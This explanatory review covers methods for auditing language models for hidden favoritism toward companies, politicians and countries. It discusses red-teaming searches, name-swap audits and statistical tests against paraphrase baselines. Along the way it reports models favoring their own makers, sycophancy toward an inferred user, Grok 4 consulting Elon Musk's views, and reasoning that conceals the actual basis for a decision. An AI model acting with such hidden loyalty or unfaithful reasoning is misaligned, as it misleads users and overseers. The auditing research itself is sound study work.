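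The searches differed more clearly in what they found, though an auditor who looked only at fitness would have rated them as equal. With embeddings and the chain rule, the best prompts of 21 groups scored above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With entailment and the chain rule, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9, but they covered seven topics. Of these prompts, 34 descended from a single starting prompt about SQL injection, a way of attacking databases. When Shelar and Desell read the prompts from one run, they found paraphrases of that prompt and of another about phishing.

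Neither rule consistently protected variety among the strongest prompts, which declined over time in every version of the search.

Grouping prompts by similar wording is a particular problem when comparing entities. Two questions that differ only in naming "Alder Bakery" or "Birch Bakery" have almost the same meaning by most measures, so they would probably join the same group, where the one that draws the worse response becomes the leader. The response scores in ToxSearch-S could in principle separate the two questions, but they measure toxicity, and a polite recommendation of Alder is no more toxic than a polite warning about Birch.

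### Axes learned from data or from human judgments

Another option is to keep the grid but let a program choose the axes. The simplest way is to compress a description of each solution into two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. This needs no human input, but the largest variation may not be the kind that matters. For instance, prompts may vary most in length and subject, while a tester cares about which company they name.

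Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the axes from judgments of similarity instead. A person sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the answer is the second, training tries to reduce

L = max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two solutions on the learned axes and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the first solution is closer to the second than to the third by at least m. The system collects new judgments as the search progresses, because axes learned from early, mostly poor solutions may not suit later ones.

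One test used a simulated robot arm, where the natural axes are the horizontal and vertical position of the hand. The QD-Score for everything the search found was 72.5 out of 100 with axes learned from judgments, 53.0 with the best automatic method and 74.8 with the true positions as axes. Learning the axes only once, at the start, gave 54.5, so most of the benefit came from updating them. In a maze task, the advantage was much smaller, with 42.0 for axes learned from judgments and 40.0 for the best automatic method.

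In these two tests, a program rather than people answered the similarity questions, using the true positions, so the results show that the method can recover axes that the judge already uses. For a third task, generating varied images from a text prompt, a model trained on human judgments answered the questions. In a blind study, 50 participants rated the resulting images as more diverse than those of an ordinary image generator in 67 percent of responses, and as less diverse in 25 percent.

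A similar method in *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also produced axes that matched human requirements better than purely data-driven ones. Neither method was tested on red-teaming prompts.

Asking judges which prompts are most alike can be ambiguous. Shown a hygiene question about Alder, a hygiene question about Birch and a refund question about Alder, one person might match the first two by topic and another might match the first and third by company. The tester can resolve this by telling the judges to match by company, but then the axis is already known and doesn't need to be learned. Learned axes seem more useful for qualities that people recognize but struggle to define, such as how manipulative a request feels.

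Guo and colleagues combine both kinds of axis. For creative writing, they compress each text's embedding into two numbers and add explicit measures of sentiment, formality and readability. On coding and writing tasks, their system covered 46 percent more of its grid than the method of Bradley and colleagues. Their system also generates text differently, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the axes alone.

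They also measured how much information the two kinds of feature share, a check that any grid designer could copy. For creative writing, it was 11 percent of the possible maximum. Overlapping axes waste cells. If two axes of ten values each always rise and fall together, only 10 of the 100 cells can be filled, and the low coverage is not evidence about the target model.

### Preset axes or discovered groups

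The main advantage of preset axes is that people can read them. Without running a search, anyone who reads Llama Guard's 14 definitions can see that none covers favoring a politician. A list of groups from ToxSearch-S doesn't allow this check, because a missing group is as ambiguous as an empty cell.

Named values are also easier to verify, because a person can tell whether a story is a romance more easily than whether a prompt belongs in a numbered group. In the experiments by Bradley and colleagues, people agreed with the language model's labels for 83 percent of the texts they checked, about as often as they agreed with each other.

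Shelar and Desell argue for discovered groups because a preset list may miss attacks that fit none of its cells. This is possible, but when they compared ToxSearch-S with RainbowPlus, they measured toxicity, spread and clusters. They did not test whether ToxSearch-S found any kind of failure that the preset grid had no place for. Finding one would be the most direct evidence for their argument.

Even in a search without preset axes, the starting prompts and the score also limit what the groups can be about. The November searches all began with the same 50 prompts from collections of harmful questions and rewarded descendants that scored high for illicit content. A search that starts from questions about crime and rewards illicit answers is unlikely to find that a model favors one party, however it forms its groups.

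The two approaches could be combined. A tester could run a search on a preset grid, group the prompts within each cell by similarity, and read a few from each group. An unlisted difference that kept appearing could become a new value or axis in the next run. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking language models to propose axes that people would care about, which could also reveal gaps before the search begins. If the tester already knows which difference matters, such as the name of a company, making it an axis from the start is simpler.

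## Large audits that swap the names of politicians and countries

Researchers already use matched probes to measure how models treat named entities, but they use a fixed list of prompts instead of searching for new ones. The largest such audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), covers 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies.

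### How the audit turns a sentence into a score

1. Write: give GPT-5.1 five random keywords and a label, such as "not credible". It writes a news-style sentence about an actor called X that implies the label without stating it, and mentions no real places or identifiable events.
2. Substitute: replace X with every entity of the relevant type in turn.
3. Ask: tell the target model to act as, say, an international policy analyst, and have it choose one label for the named entity from a short list.
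4. Record: note the probability that the model gives to each label.
5. Compare: score each entity against all the others on the same sentence.

In one example, the keywords included "taskforce" and "chance", and GPT-5.1 wrote about a country, X, hastily assembling a taskforce that had little chance of changing anything. The right answer is "not credible" for any country.

The audit has 12 tasks, four for each type of entity. For politicians, the model judges leadership, the intent behind a policy, the severity of misconduct and the sentiment of the sentence. For countries, it judges breaches of international law, humanitarian resilience, diplomatic credibility and sentiment. Each task has about 1,000 sentences, for a total of 12,300. The audit runs each pair of entity and sentence on 16 open models, in three languages and with four prompt formats, which makes 192 versions and about 1.9 billion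 data points.

Each label has a weight, and better labels have higher weights. The raw score s is the sum of the weights multiplied by their probabilities. The audit then computes

δ = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores that all entities of that type get on the same sentence. An entity's bias score is its average δ over many sentences. Suppose "credible" has a weight of 2 and "not credible" a weight of 1, and the model gives an invented country a 40 percent chance of being credible. Its raw score is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.4. If the average country gets 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, δ is 0.5.

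This is a preference gap, but dividing by σ hides its size. If a country's chance of being called credible is always 0.1 percentage points above average, and the standard deviation is also 0.1 points, its bias score is 1, though its label would almost never change. If another model puts the country 30 points above average in half the sentences and 30 points below in the other half, the country's score is about 0. A high score therefore means the model leans consistently in one direction, though perhaps only slightly.

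### Politicians and countries

| Groups compared | Average bias scores | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Center, center-left and left politicians; right and far-right politicians | 0.040; −0.052 | 0.96 |
| Female politicians; male politicians | 0.075; −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Western countries; Global South countries | 0.277; −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Western companies; Global South companies | 0.045; −0.023 | 0.60 |

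Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The political gap has a d of 0.96 even though it is only 0.092, less than a tenth of a standard deviation on a typical sentence. Each politician's score is an average over thousands of sentences in 192 versions, so most politicians' scores are close together and even a small gap produces a large d. The large d shows that the groups reliably differ, but we can infer little from it about how often a politician's party changes an answer. The gap between countries is more than three times as wide as the political gap.

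Part of the political gap could be a gender gap, because women make up 23 percent of the center-to-left group and 13 percent of the right and far-right group. If the gender gap is the same across parties, this difference in the share of women accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.092 political gap.

Some individual politicians and countries are much further from average. Donald Trump scored −0.87, and Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, scored +0.55. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26.

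The results also depend on the task, so an average over tasks can hide preferences that point in opposite directions. Far-right politicians scored −0.131 when the model judged the intent behind a policy, where the less favorable labels were "populism" and "lobbying". They scored 0.017 on leadership, slightly above the other groups. Israel averaged 0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law. The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom also scored poorly on that task, while Ukraine and Taiwan scored well.

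Because the sentence determines the right label, a model influenced by the name should make more mistakes. Models were less accurate for entities with extreme scores in either direction. Elbouanani and colleagues nonetheless warn against reading the scores as unfairness, since the scores may reflect what a model has learned about an entity's reputation. A model may have learned little about obscure politicians beyond their names. The pairs that models treated most alike often shared a first name, such as the Polish politicians Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz.

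### Do invented sentences give the same answer as real ones?

GPT-5.1 wrote all of the audit's sentences, so the results might not hold for real text. To check, Elbouanani and colleagues took four existing collections of news sentences, political posts, financial text and fact-checked statements. They replaced the original names with a placeholder and had GPT-5.1 rewrite sentences that gave away details such as gender or a specific policy. They then generated synthetic sentences for the same tasks and scored every entity on both sets. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 across seven models and three languages, and was mostly above 0.8.

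This is good evidence that synthetic sentences rank entities in roughly the right order. But a correlation doesn't show whether the gaps are the same size, and the rewriting may have made the natural sentences more like the synthetic ones. None of the collections covered countries, which had the largest gap in the audit. The check covered only sentiment, stance and truthfulness, so most of the 12 tasks, including breaches of international law, weren't tested on natural sentences.

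An earlier study that used only real sentences, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025), further supports the finding for politicians. It inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and tested seven models in six languages. The models again rated sentences about left and center politicians more positively than the same sentences about right and far-right politicians. Replacing the politicians' names with plausible invented ones made the models' answers more consistent.

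### Changing the language, model and prompt

To compare conditions, the 2026 audit uses the average size of the bias scores, ignoring their sign.

| Condition | Average size of bias scores |
|---|---|
| English; Chinese; Russian | 0.203; 0.085; 0.088 |
| Larger models; smaller models | 0.105; 0.076 |
| Prompt with worked examples; without | 0.092; 0.074 |
| Labels as numbers; labels as words | 0.088; 0.076 |

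The same groups scored highest in every condition. China and Russia each scored slightly lower when the prompts were in that country's language than when they were in English.

Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that bias is stronger in English and in larger models. But these figures are divided by σ, so they could also rise if a model merely became more consistent. That seems plausible for larger models, which in the 2025 study also gave more similar answers across languages. Comparing the scores before division would show whether swapping names also changes the answers more.

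The audit also reports that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, reduces bias from 0.432 to 0.346. This finding is uncertain because the paper gives the same two numbers for a different quantity, the variation between languages. The reported effect size is also only 0.086, which is negligible on the paper's own scale.

### Asking models to rate world leaders

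A simpler way to look for favoritism is to ask models for their opinions. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, had four models rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable). The models were GPT-4o and Grok from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The researchers collected between 1,200 and 10,000 responses from each model over three days in March 2025. The questions covered six leaders and their handling of the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

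All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favorably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavorably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping, its home country's leader, favorably overall, but it still rated Macron higher. It also gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of the countries and regions on its list. Mistral did not favor Macron, its home country's leader, compared with either other models or other leaders.

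Two entities may deserve different treatment, so name-swapping alone can't show that a model is biased. Comparing models helps with this problem. Macron's and Xi's records are the same whichever model rates them, so those records can't explain why DeepSeek rates Xi higher than GPT-4o does. The comparison still doesn't show which model is closer to the truth.

DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favorably in Chinese than in English, which suggests that part of a model's favoritism comes from its training text.

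Chang and colleagues also tested whether viewing a leader favorably makes a model more likely to agree with false claims about that leader. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favorably to view a leader, then asked how much the models agreed with claims such as that Putin rides bears. Agreement with flattering falsehoods rose steeply with the assigned favorability. The effect on agreement with attacking falsehoods was weaker, especially for GPT-4o. Because the researchers assigned the opinions, this mainly shows that a model can play a supporter consistently. It does not show that DeepSeek's own higher rating of Xi makes it more likely to repeat falsehoods about him.

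### Writing about American and Chinese issues

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate a president from 1 to 5, but they often ask for help with writing. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, therefore used writing requests. They grouped 13,374 news articles by subject and picked 60 political issues, 30 for each country. They put each issue into 100 realistic requests, such as one for a report outline or a letter to a boss, with three ways of framing the issue and in two languages:

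60 × 100 × 3 × 2 = 36,000 prompts

Four models answered every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each response as only or mostly supportive of the issue, neutral, mostly or only critical, or a refusal. Its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 500 responses. The table shows the share of supportive responses minus the share of critical ones, in percentage points.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
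|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On Chinese issues, switching from English to Chinese made every model 17 to 43 points more supportive. Models differed less from each other within the same language, by at most 14 points in English and 39 in Chinese. Lim and Röttger also found that language mattered slightly more than a model's country of origin when they used a measure that compares the full distribution of labels. On US issues, the American models were more supportive than the Chinese ones in both languages.

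The prompts for the two countries aren't matched, because they cover different issues. One Chinese issue is the treatment of Uyghurs, and one US issue is how the country deals with gun violence. Supporting an issue also doesn't always mean supporting the country. For example, the US list includes the role of China's giant pandas in diplomacy. The table therefore works well for comparing languages and models, but is poorly suited to deciding whether a model prefers China or the United States.

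Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked models to agree or disagree with a statement and with its reverse, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12. All 11 models shifted toward China when asked in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. Asking in Portuguese shifted them by only 0.12, so the effect is mostly specific to Mandarin.

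These results seem to contradict the 1.9-billion-point audit, in which China scored slightly lower when the prompts were in Chinese. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Labeling a sentence about an invented event leaves little room for political argument, whereas writing about Xi's approach to governance lets the model draw on its training text in that language. An auditor who ran only the labeling test would have concluded that Chinese prompts do not make models more favorable to China.

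### What a fixed list of prompts covers

Swapping names in a fixed list of prompts has several advantages over an adaptive search. Every entity gets the same sentences, whereas an archive may hold a different prompt for each company. Testing hundreds of entities also provides a large comparison group. Another team can run the same list on next year's model and compare the results. Auditors can also use a fixed list to estimate how often favoritism occurs across a defined set of situations, whereas a search deliberately collects the worst cases.

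The audit's weakness is that it covers a narrow range of situations. Multiplying sentences by entities, models, languages and prompt formats produces 1.9 billion data points, but they all come from 12 labeling tasks, and adding more companies would not widen that range. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to open-ended text. The model also doesn't give advice, write code or act as an agent in any of the 12 tasks.

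Name-swapping also works only on prompts that name an entity. For example, a coding assistant might always install the same company's software when users ask it to add payments to a website without naming a payment company. This preference has commercial consequences, but the prompt contains no name to swap. The question that led Grok 4 to look up Elon Musk's opinions did not mention him either.

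A few recent studies suggest what such lists may miss.

- *Forecasts.* *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a social media post that tagged an AI company and asked how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 percent higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 percent lower when it tagged Google, and GPT-5.5's did not change for OpenAI.
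- *The model's supposed identity.* In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever AI company matched the identity the researchers had given them, even if it was false. A list that never mentions the model's identity would miss this reversal.
- *The person asking.* *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on a standard political questionnaire, but that their answers shifted a lot when the prompt indicated a conservative Republican user.
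- *Agents.* In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" while replying about subjects such as Hong Kong politics. This is a single case, and the error messages don't reveal the cause, but a test that only asks for labels would not have found it.

An auditor could add each of these to the list, but only once somebody had thought of it.

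### A small average and a loyalty to one entity

Averages are useful for finding broad tendencies, such as a model's preference for rich countries, but much less useful for finding a hidden loyalty, which may concern one entity in a few situations.

Suppose an audit scores two invented companies on 1,000 sentences each. Alder Energy gets δ = 0.05 on every sentence. Birch Energy gets 0 on 990 sentences and 5 on the ten that concern price-fixing. Both have a bias score of

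(1,000 × 0.05) / 1,000 = (990 × 0 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.05

Alder's advantage is too small to matter in most uses. Birch's could mean that the model excuses Birch whenever a regulator would want the model to be strict. Grouping companies by region hides the difference further. If Birch is one of 200 companies from its region, its ten sentences raise the region's average by only 0.00025. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty would have good reason to limit it to a few sentences.

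A high average doesn't prove loyalty either. Google had the highest score of any company in the audit, +0.82, but the 16 models came from Meta, Alibaba, Cohere and Mistral, which had no obvious reason to promote Google. Google's reputation in the training data is a more likely cause.

An average across all entities can hide unequal treatment of one of them. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models pairs of invented conflicts in which the aggressor and the target swapped places. A judge scored how differently each model treated the two versions, from 0 to 15. On pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models averaged 4.16, less than the 4.53 of the American model GPT-OSS-20B. But the Qwen model's scores were 2.43 points higher when China was involved than for other pairs, while no model outside the Qwen family had a difference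 above 0.55. The score measures unequal treatment in either direction, so this difference is a reason to examine how the model treats China, but it doesn't show that the model favors China.

An audit can also test a particular suspicion. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how models respond to news stories about their own maker and about other companies. On its scale, 0 means equal treatment and 1 means that a model is entirely favorable to its maker and entirely unfavorable to other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15. Such a test is more sensitive to loyalty than an average over 1,200 companies, but the auditor has to guess the beneficiary. A model with a hidden loyalty to a supplier, a politician or a foreign state could still score 0.

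## Separating favoritism from sensitivity to wording

If a model treats two companies differently in matched probes, the cause may be the companies themselves or just the change in wording. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. The name-swap audits averaged each entity's score over many sentences, which removes much of this effect. A search that returns individual prompts needs another way to rule out sensitivity to wording.

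Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, showed that a swap on its own can make sensitivity to wording look like favoritism. They collected 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing patients, excluding those where gender mattered medically, and swapped all the words that indicated the patient's gender. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent of its answers, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

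A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant, so the larger model seemed to react to gender, but in far fewer than 7.4 percent of its answers.

### Why a swap needs a paraphrase of similar length

An edit that changes a prompt's meaning also changes its wording. Replacing "Alder" with "Birch" changes which bakery the question is about, but it also gives the model a different string of characters with different associations. In causal inference, this is a compound treatment, and an auditor who only swaps names sees the combined effect. The paraphrase baseline, which is the change in output when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, estimates how much the wording contributes.

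The swap replaces "Alder" with "Birch" in the question about whether to order again from Alder Bakery after a late cake. A paraphrase might keep "Alder" and replace "refunded" with "returned". The paraphrase should change about as much text as the swap, because bigger edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 medical cases to different degrees and asked a small Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) altered 6 percent of the answers, while those that changed 60 percent altered 14 percent. A paraphrase that changes much more text than the swap could therefore hide real favoritism, and one that changes much less could make ordinary sensitivity to wording look like favoritism.

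### The paired test

The share of answers that change is a crude measure. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model's most likely answer is still "yes", so the measure registers nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the probabilities themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of answer probabilities P and Q, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

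where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(k) × log₂(P(k) / M(k)) over all possible answers k. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for Alder and 0.6 for Birch. Then P = (0.9, 0.1), Q = (0.6, 0.4) and M = (0.75, 0.25), so

KL(P‖M) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.75) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.105

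KL(Q‖M) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.75) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) ≈ 0.078

JSD = (0.105 + 0.078) / 2 ≈ 0.091

If the paraphrase lowers the probability of "yes" for Alder from 0.9 to 0.8, the divergence from the original answer is about 0.014. The swap then moves the answer by 0.091 − 0.014 = 0.077 more than the paraphrase does.

The paired test repeats this subtraction for every prompt and checks whether the average difference is above zero by more than chance would explain. The table adds three more invented prompts.

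| Prompt | Divergence under swap | Divergence under paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late cake | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.077 |
| Wrong order | 0.030 | 0.040 | −0.010 |
| Rude clerk | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Stale bread | 0.012 | 0.015 | −0.003 |

The average difference is 0.0235 and the standard deviation is 0.040. The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

t = 0.0235 / (0.040 / √4) ≈ 1.2

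With four prompts, t would have to exceed about 2.35 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The late cake prompt looks like clear favoritism by itself, but the four prompts together don't establish it.

### How many earlier findings survive

Yang and colleagues used this approach to revisit MedPerturb, a study that had found models more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and writing style. The data consisted of 100 medical cases with three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. The researchers swapped the gender, removed it, made the text sound uncertain, or made it more colorful with exclamations and words like "really". With two Llama models and five measures of change, this made

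4 edits × 3 questions × 2 models × 5 measures = 120 tests

Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant against the paraphrase baseline after correction for multiple testing. All five involved colorful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender.

The measured effect of style depended heavily on the baseline. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, adding one irrelevant sentence to each case about a family member coming to the appointment. On the question about managing at home, colorful language changed 10 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than the irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more than the paraphrase did. The colorful versions changed far more text than the added sentence did, so much of the apparent effect of style was probably due to the amount of text changed.

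Running the same prompt several times is also not enough, because it measures how much answers vary by chance but not how much they depend on wording. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the original prompt did, but 12 of those 14 changes did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the drop from 14 to 2.

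A test this strict could miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tried it on an obvious one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed 87 and 96 percent of their answers, far above the baseline. The test can therefore detect a strong effect, but with 100 cases it may miss a weak one. Paraphrases can also alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. If the test finds no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model is impartial.

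### Finding out whom the model favors

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the size of a difference but not its direction. It is 0.091 whether the model prefers Alder or Birch, so a model that favors Alder in half the prompts and Birch in the other half can score the same as one that always favors Alder.

Signed regression separates these cases. It uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". For each prompt i, the auditor calculates the shift Δᵢ, which is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. A variable dᵢ is +1 if the swap puts Alder into the prompt and −1 if it takes Alder out. The regression is

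Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + error

and β estimates how much naming Alder instead of Birch raises the log-odds. Because dᵢ is always +1 or −1, the estimate is simply the average of dᵢ × Δᵢ. Here are two invented models.

| Swap | dᵢ | Shift in model A | Shift in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch to Alder | +1 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Birch to Alder | +1 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Alder to Birch | −1 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Alder to Birch | −1 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
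| Estimate of β | | 1.8 | 0 |

Both models react equally strongly to the names, but only model A consistently favors one.

Yang and colleagues used this method on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two Qwen models for each person's profession before and after swapping the person's gender. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, a highly significant effect. If a model had been evenly split, this shift would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50 to about 38 percent. But the models were usually so confident that it rarely changed their answers. The gender swap changed under 1 percentage point more answers than the paraphrase did.

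The direction of an effect also matters for interpreting Yang and colleagues' least expected result. They revisited DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yet none of the 14 comparisons of race, gender and age was significant against the paraphrase baseline, and they conclude that the demographic effects were indistinguishable from the effect of rewording.

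However, those tests measured only the size of a shift, not its direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while a swap raises them by 1 every time. The two edits can have the same average divergence, but only the swap favors anyone. Yang and colleagues say their regression doesn't apply as directly here, because every comparison uses the same reference person. An auditor could still compare the average signed shift under the swap with that under the paraphrase. In an audit for favoritism, that comparison should count for more than the unsigned test.

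The divergence measures also require the model's answer probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models and of little use for long, open-ended responses. An auditor can instead sample each prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears, or compare scores from a judge, though this takes more model calls.

### Having a model propose the biases

All of these tests require somebody to choose the attribute first. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice for three tasks in which a model reasons in writing and then decides yes or no: hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Its pipeline searches for attributes that change the decision but are not cited in the model's reasoning.

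1. Sample: sort the applications into ten groups by similarity and take three from each.
2. Propose: show these 30 applications to a language model and ask which attributes might influence a biased person. The model doesn't see the target model's responses.
3. Vary: have another model write two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
4. Check: have a judge rate whether the two versions differ only in that attribute, and drop the attribute if fewer than 75 percent of the rated pairs are good enough.
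5. Test: send the pairs to the target model, starting with about 200 and adding more in stages. Stop early if the evidence is already strong or a significant result has become very unlikely.
6. Filter: drop any attribute that the target model cites as a reason in more than 30 percent of the relevant responses.

The statistical test, McNemar's test, uses only pairs in which the two versions got different decisions. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model accepts only the version with the attribute 65 times and only the version without it 35 times. The effect is (65 − 35) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points, and the test statistic is

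(65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 9

which corresponds to p ≈ 0.003. That would be convincing for a single attribute. But if the pipeline tests 90 attributes, several will probably look significant by chance at the 5 percent level, so the pipeline divides the threshold by the number of attributes: 0.05 / 90 ≈ 0.0006. The invented result fails, although the same proportions in 2,000 pairs would pass.

This pipeline has no paraphrase baseline, but McNemar's test partly controls for sensitivity to wording. If rewording flips decisions at random, the flips should be about equally common in each direction and cancel out. They don't cancel out if the version with the attribute is also consistently better written or more detailed, so the quality check in step 4 is important. That check removed 42 percent of the proposed attributes. For example, versions meant to vary the prestige of an applicant's college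 often changed the degree as well.

### What the pipeline found and how far to trust it

Across seven models, the pipeline reported 52 biases with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. The table gives some of the larger ones.

| Task | Model | Favored version | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | minority ethnicity | 6.0 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | female | 6.0 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black | 5.1 |
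| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | proficient English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | formal tone | 4.4 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | fluent Spanish | 4.0 |

All the gender biases favored women, and all the race or ethnicity biases favored minorities. An earlier manual study had found the gender and race biases in hiring, but the biases about language and tone were new.

One pair of loan applications shows why the written reasoning is a poor guide. Both came from a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 found the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan, and neither explanation cited ethnicity.

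The count of 52 overstates the number of different biases because it includes several versions of the same one, just as near-copies in an archive inflate its count of weaknesses. For instance, of Claude Sonnet 4's six hiring biases, four concern gender and two concern race.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan task five times on one model. The pipeline found a gender bias every time, biases about English and tone four times, and a bias about ethnicity twice, and no run contradicted another. They also rewrote the test versions for nine hiring attributes three times each, and the direction of every effect stayed the same. The sizes were less stable. For example, one measure of favoring women gave 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. The five attributes that the pipeline had not flagged had an average effect of 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the four it had flagged, so an unflagged attribute may matter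 as much as a flagged one.

In another check, they secretly instructed a model to favor or disfavor applicants with a certain attribute and to hide this in its reasoning. The pipeline detected 34 of 40 such biases and identified the direction correctly each time. But the attributes came from the list the pipeline had already proposed for the same task, so the check doesn't show whether it could find a bias that wasn't on its list.

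Thinking of the right attribute to test is the harder problem in an audit for favoritism. The pipeline tests only attributes that a model proposes after reading 30 applications. Its instructions ask for general categories and forbid named companies in the suggested edits, so it would more likely test whether a famous employer helps an applicant than whether Birch Energy does. An auditor could change these instructions. Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest that evolutionary algorithms could improve coverage by repeatedly refining and discarding proposed attributes, much as a quality-diversity search does with prompts.

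An auditor looking for favoritism should also keep the attributes that step 6 discards, because a model that openly favors one company's products is still showing favoritism. In a follow-up test on hiring, for example, proficient English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the pipeline excluded this attribute because the model's stated reasons included it.

The study cost about $5,000, or $97 per reported bias, mostly for the target models' responses. Each entity an auditor adds would raise this cost.

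### When the facts justify different treatment

Even a large and statistically solid preference gap may be justified. Neither Yang's method nor Arcuschin's can determine whether it is, as both groups acknowledge. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that a fair model should sometimes treat groups differently for legitimate reasons, but that doing so in the wrong situation is discrimination. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) illustrates this with two questions about raising the representation of social groups in an occupation. It assumes no relevant disparity among sewing machine operators, so the model should treat all groups alike. It assumes some groups are underrepresented among college teachers, so a different answer for those groups is reasonable.

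*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to label 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. In 1,737 pairs, labeled invariant, both prompts should get the same advice in the same tone, as with cooking instructions. Another 379 are labeled dependent because the correct answer changes, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. The remaining 466 are labeled agnostic because it is acceptable for the answers to be the same or different, as with advice before a blind date.

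A pair counts as dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answer has to name different people, if the attribute affects a health or other risk, or if the relevant resources differ between groups. Nobody seems to have published such labels for companies, parties or states, but the same scheme could work for them. These examples are invented:

| Label | Prompt with the name of a state filled in | What a difference would suggest |
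|---|---|---|
| Invariant | "Correct the grammar in this press release from the government of X." | favoritism, if it exceeds the paraphrase baseline |
| Dependent | "How dangerous is it to travel to X this month?" | nothing, until someone checks the facts |
| Agnostic | "Write a toast for the ambassador of X." | little, unless one state's toasts are consistently warmer |

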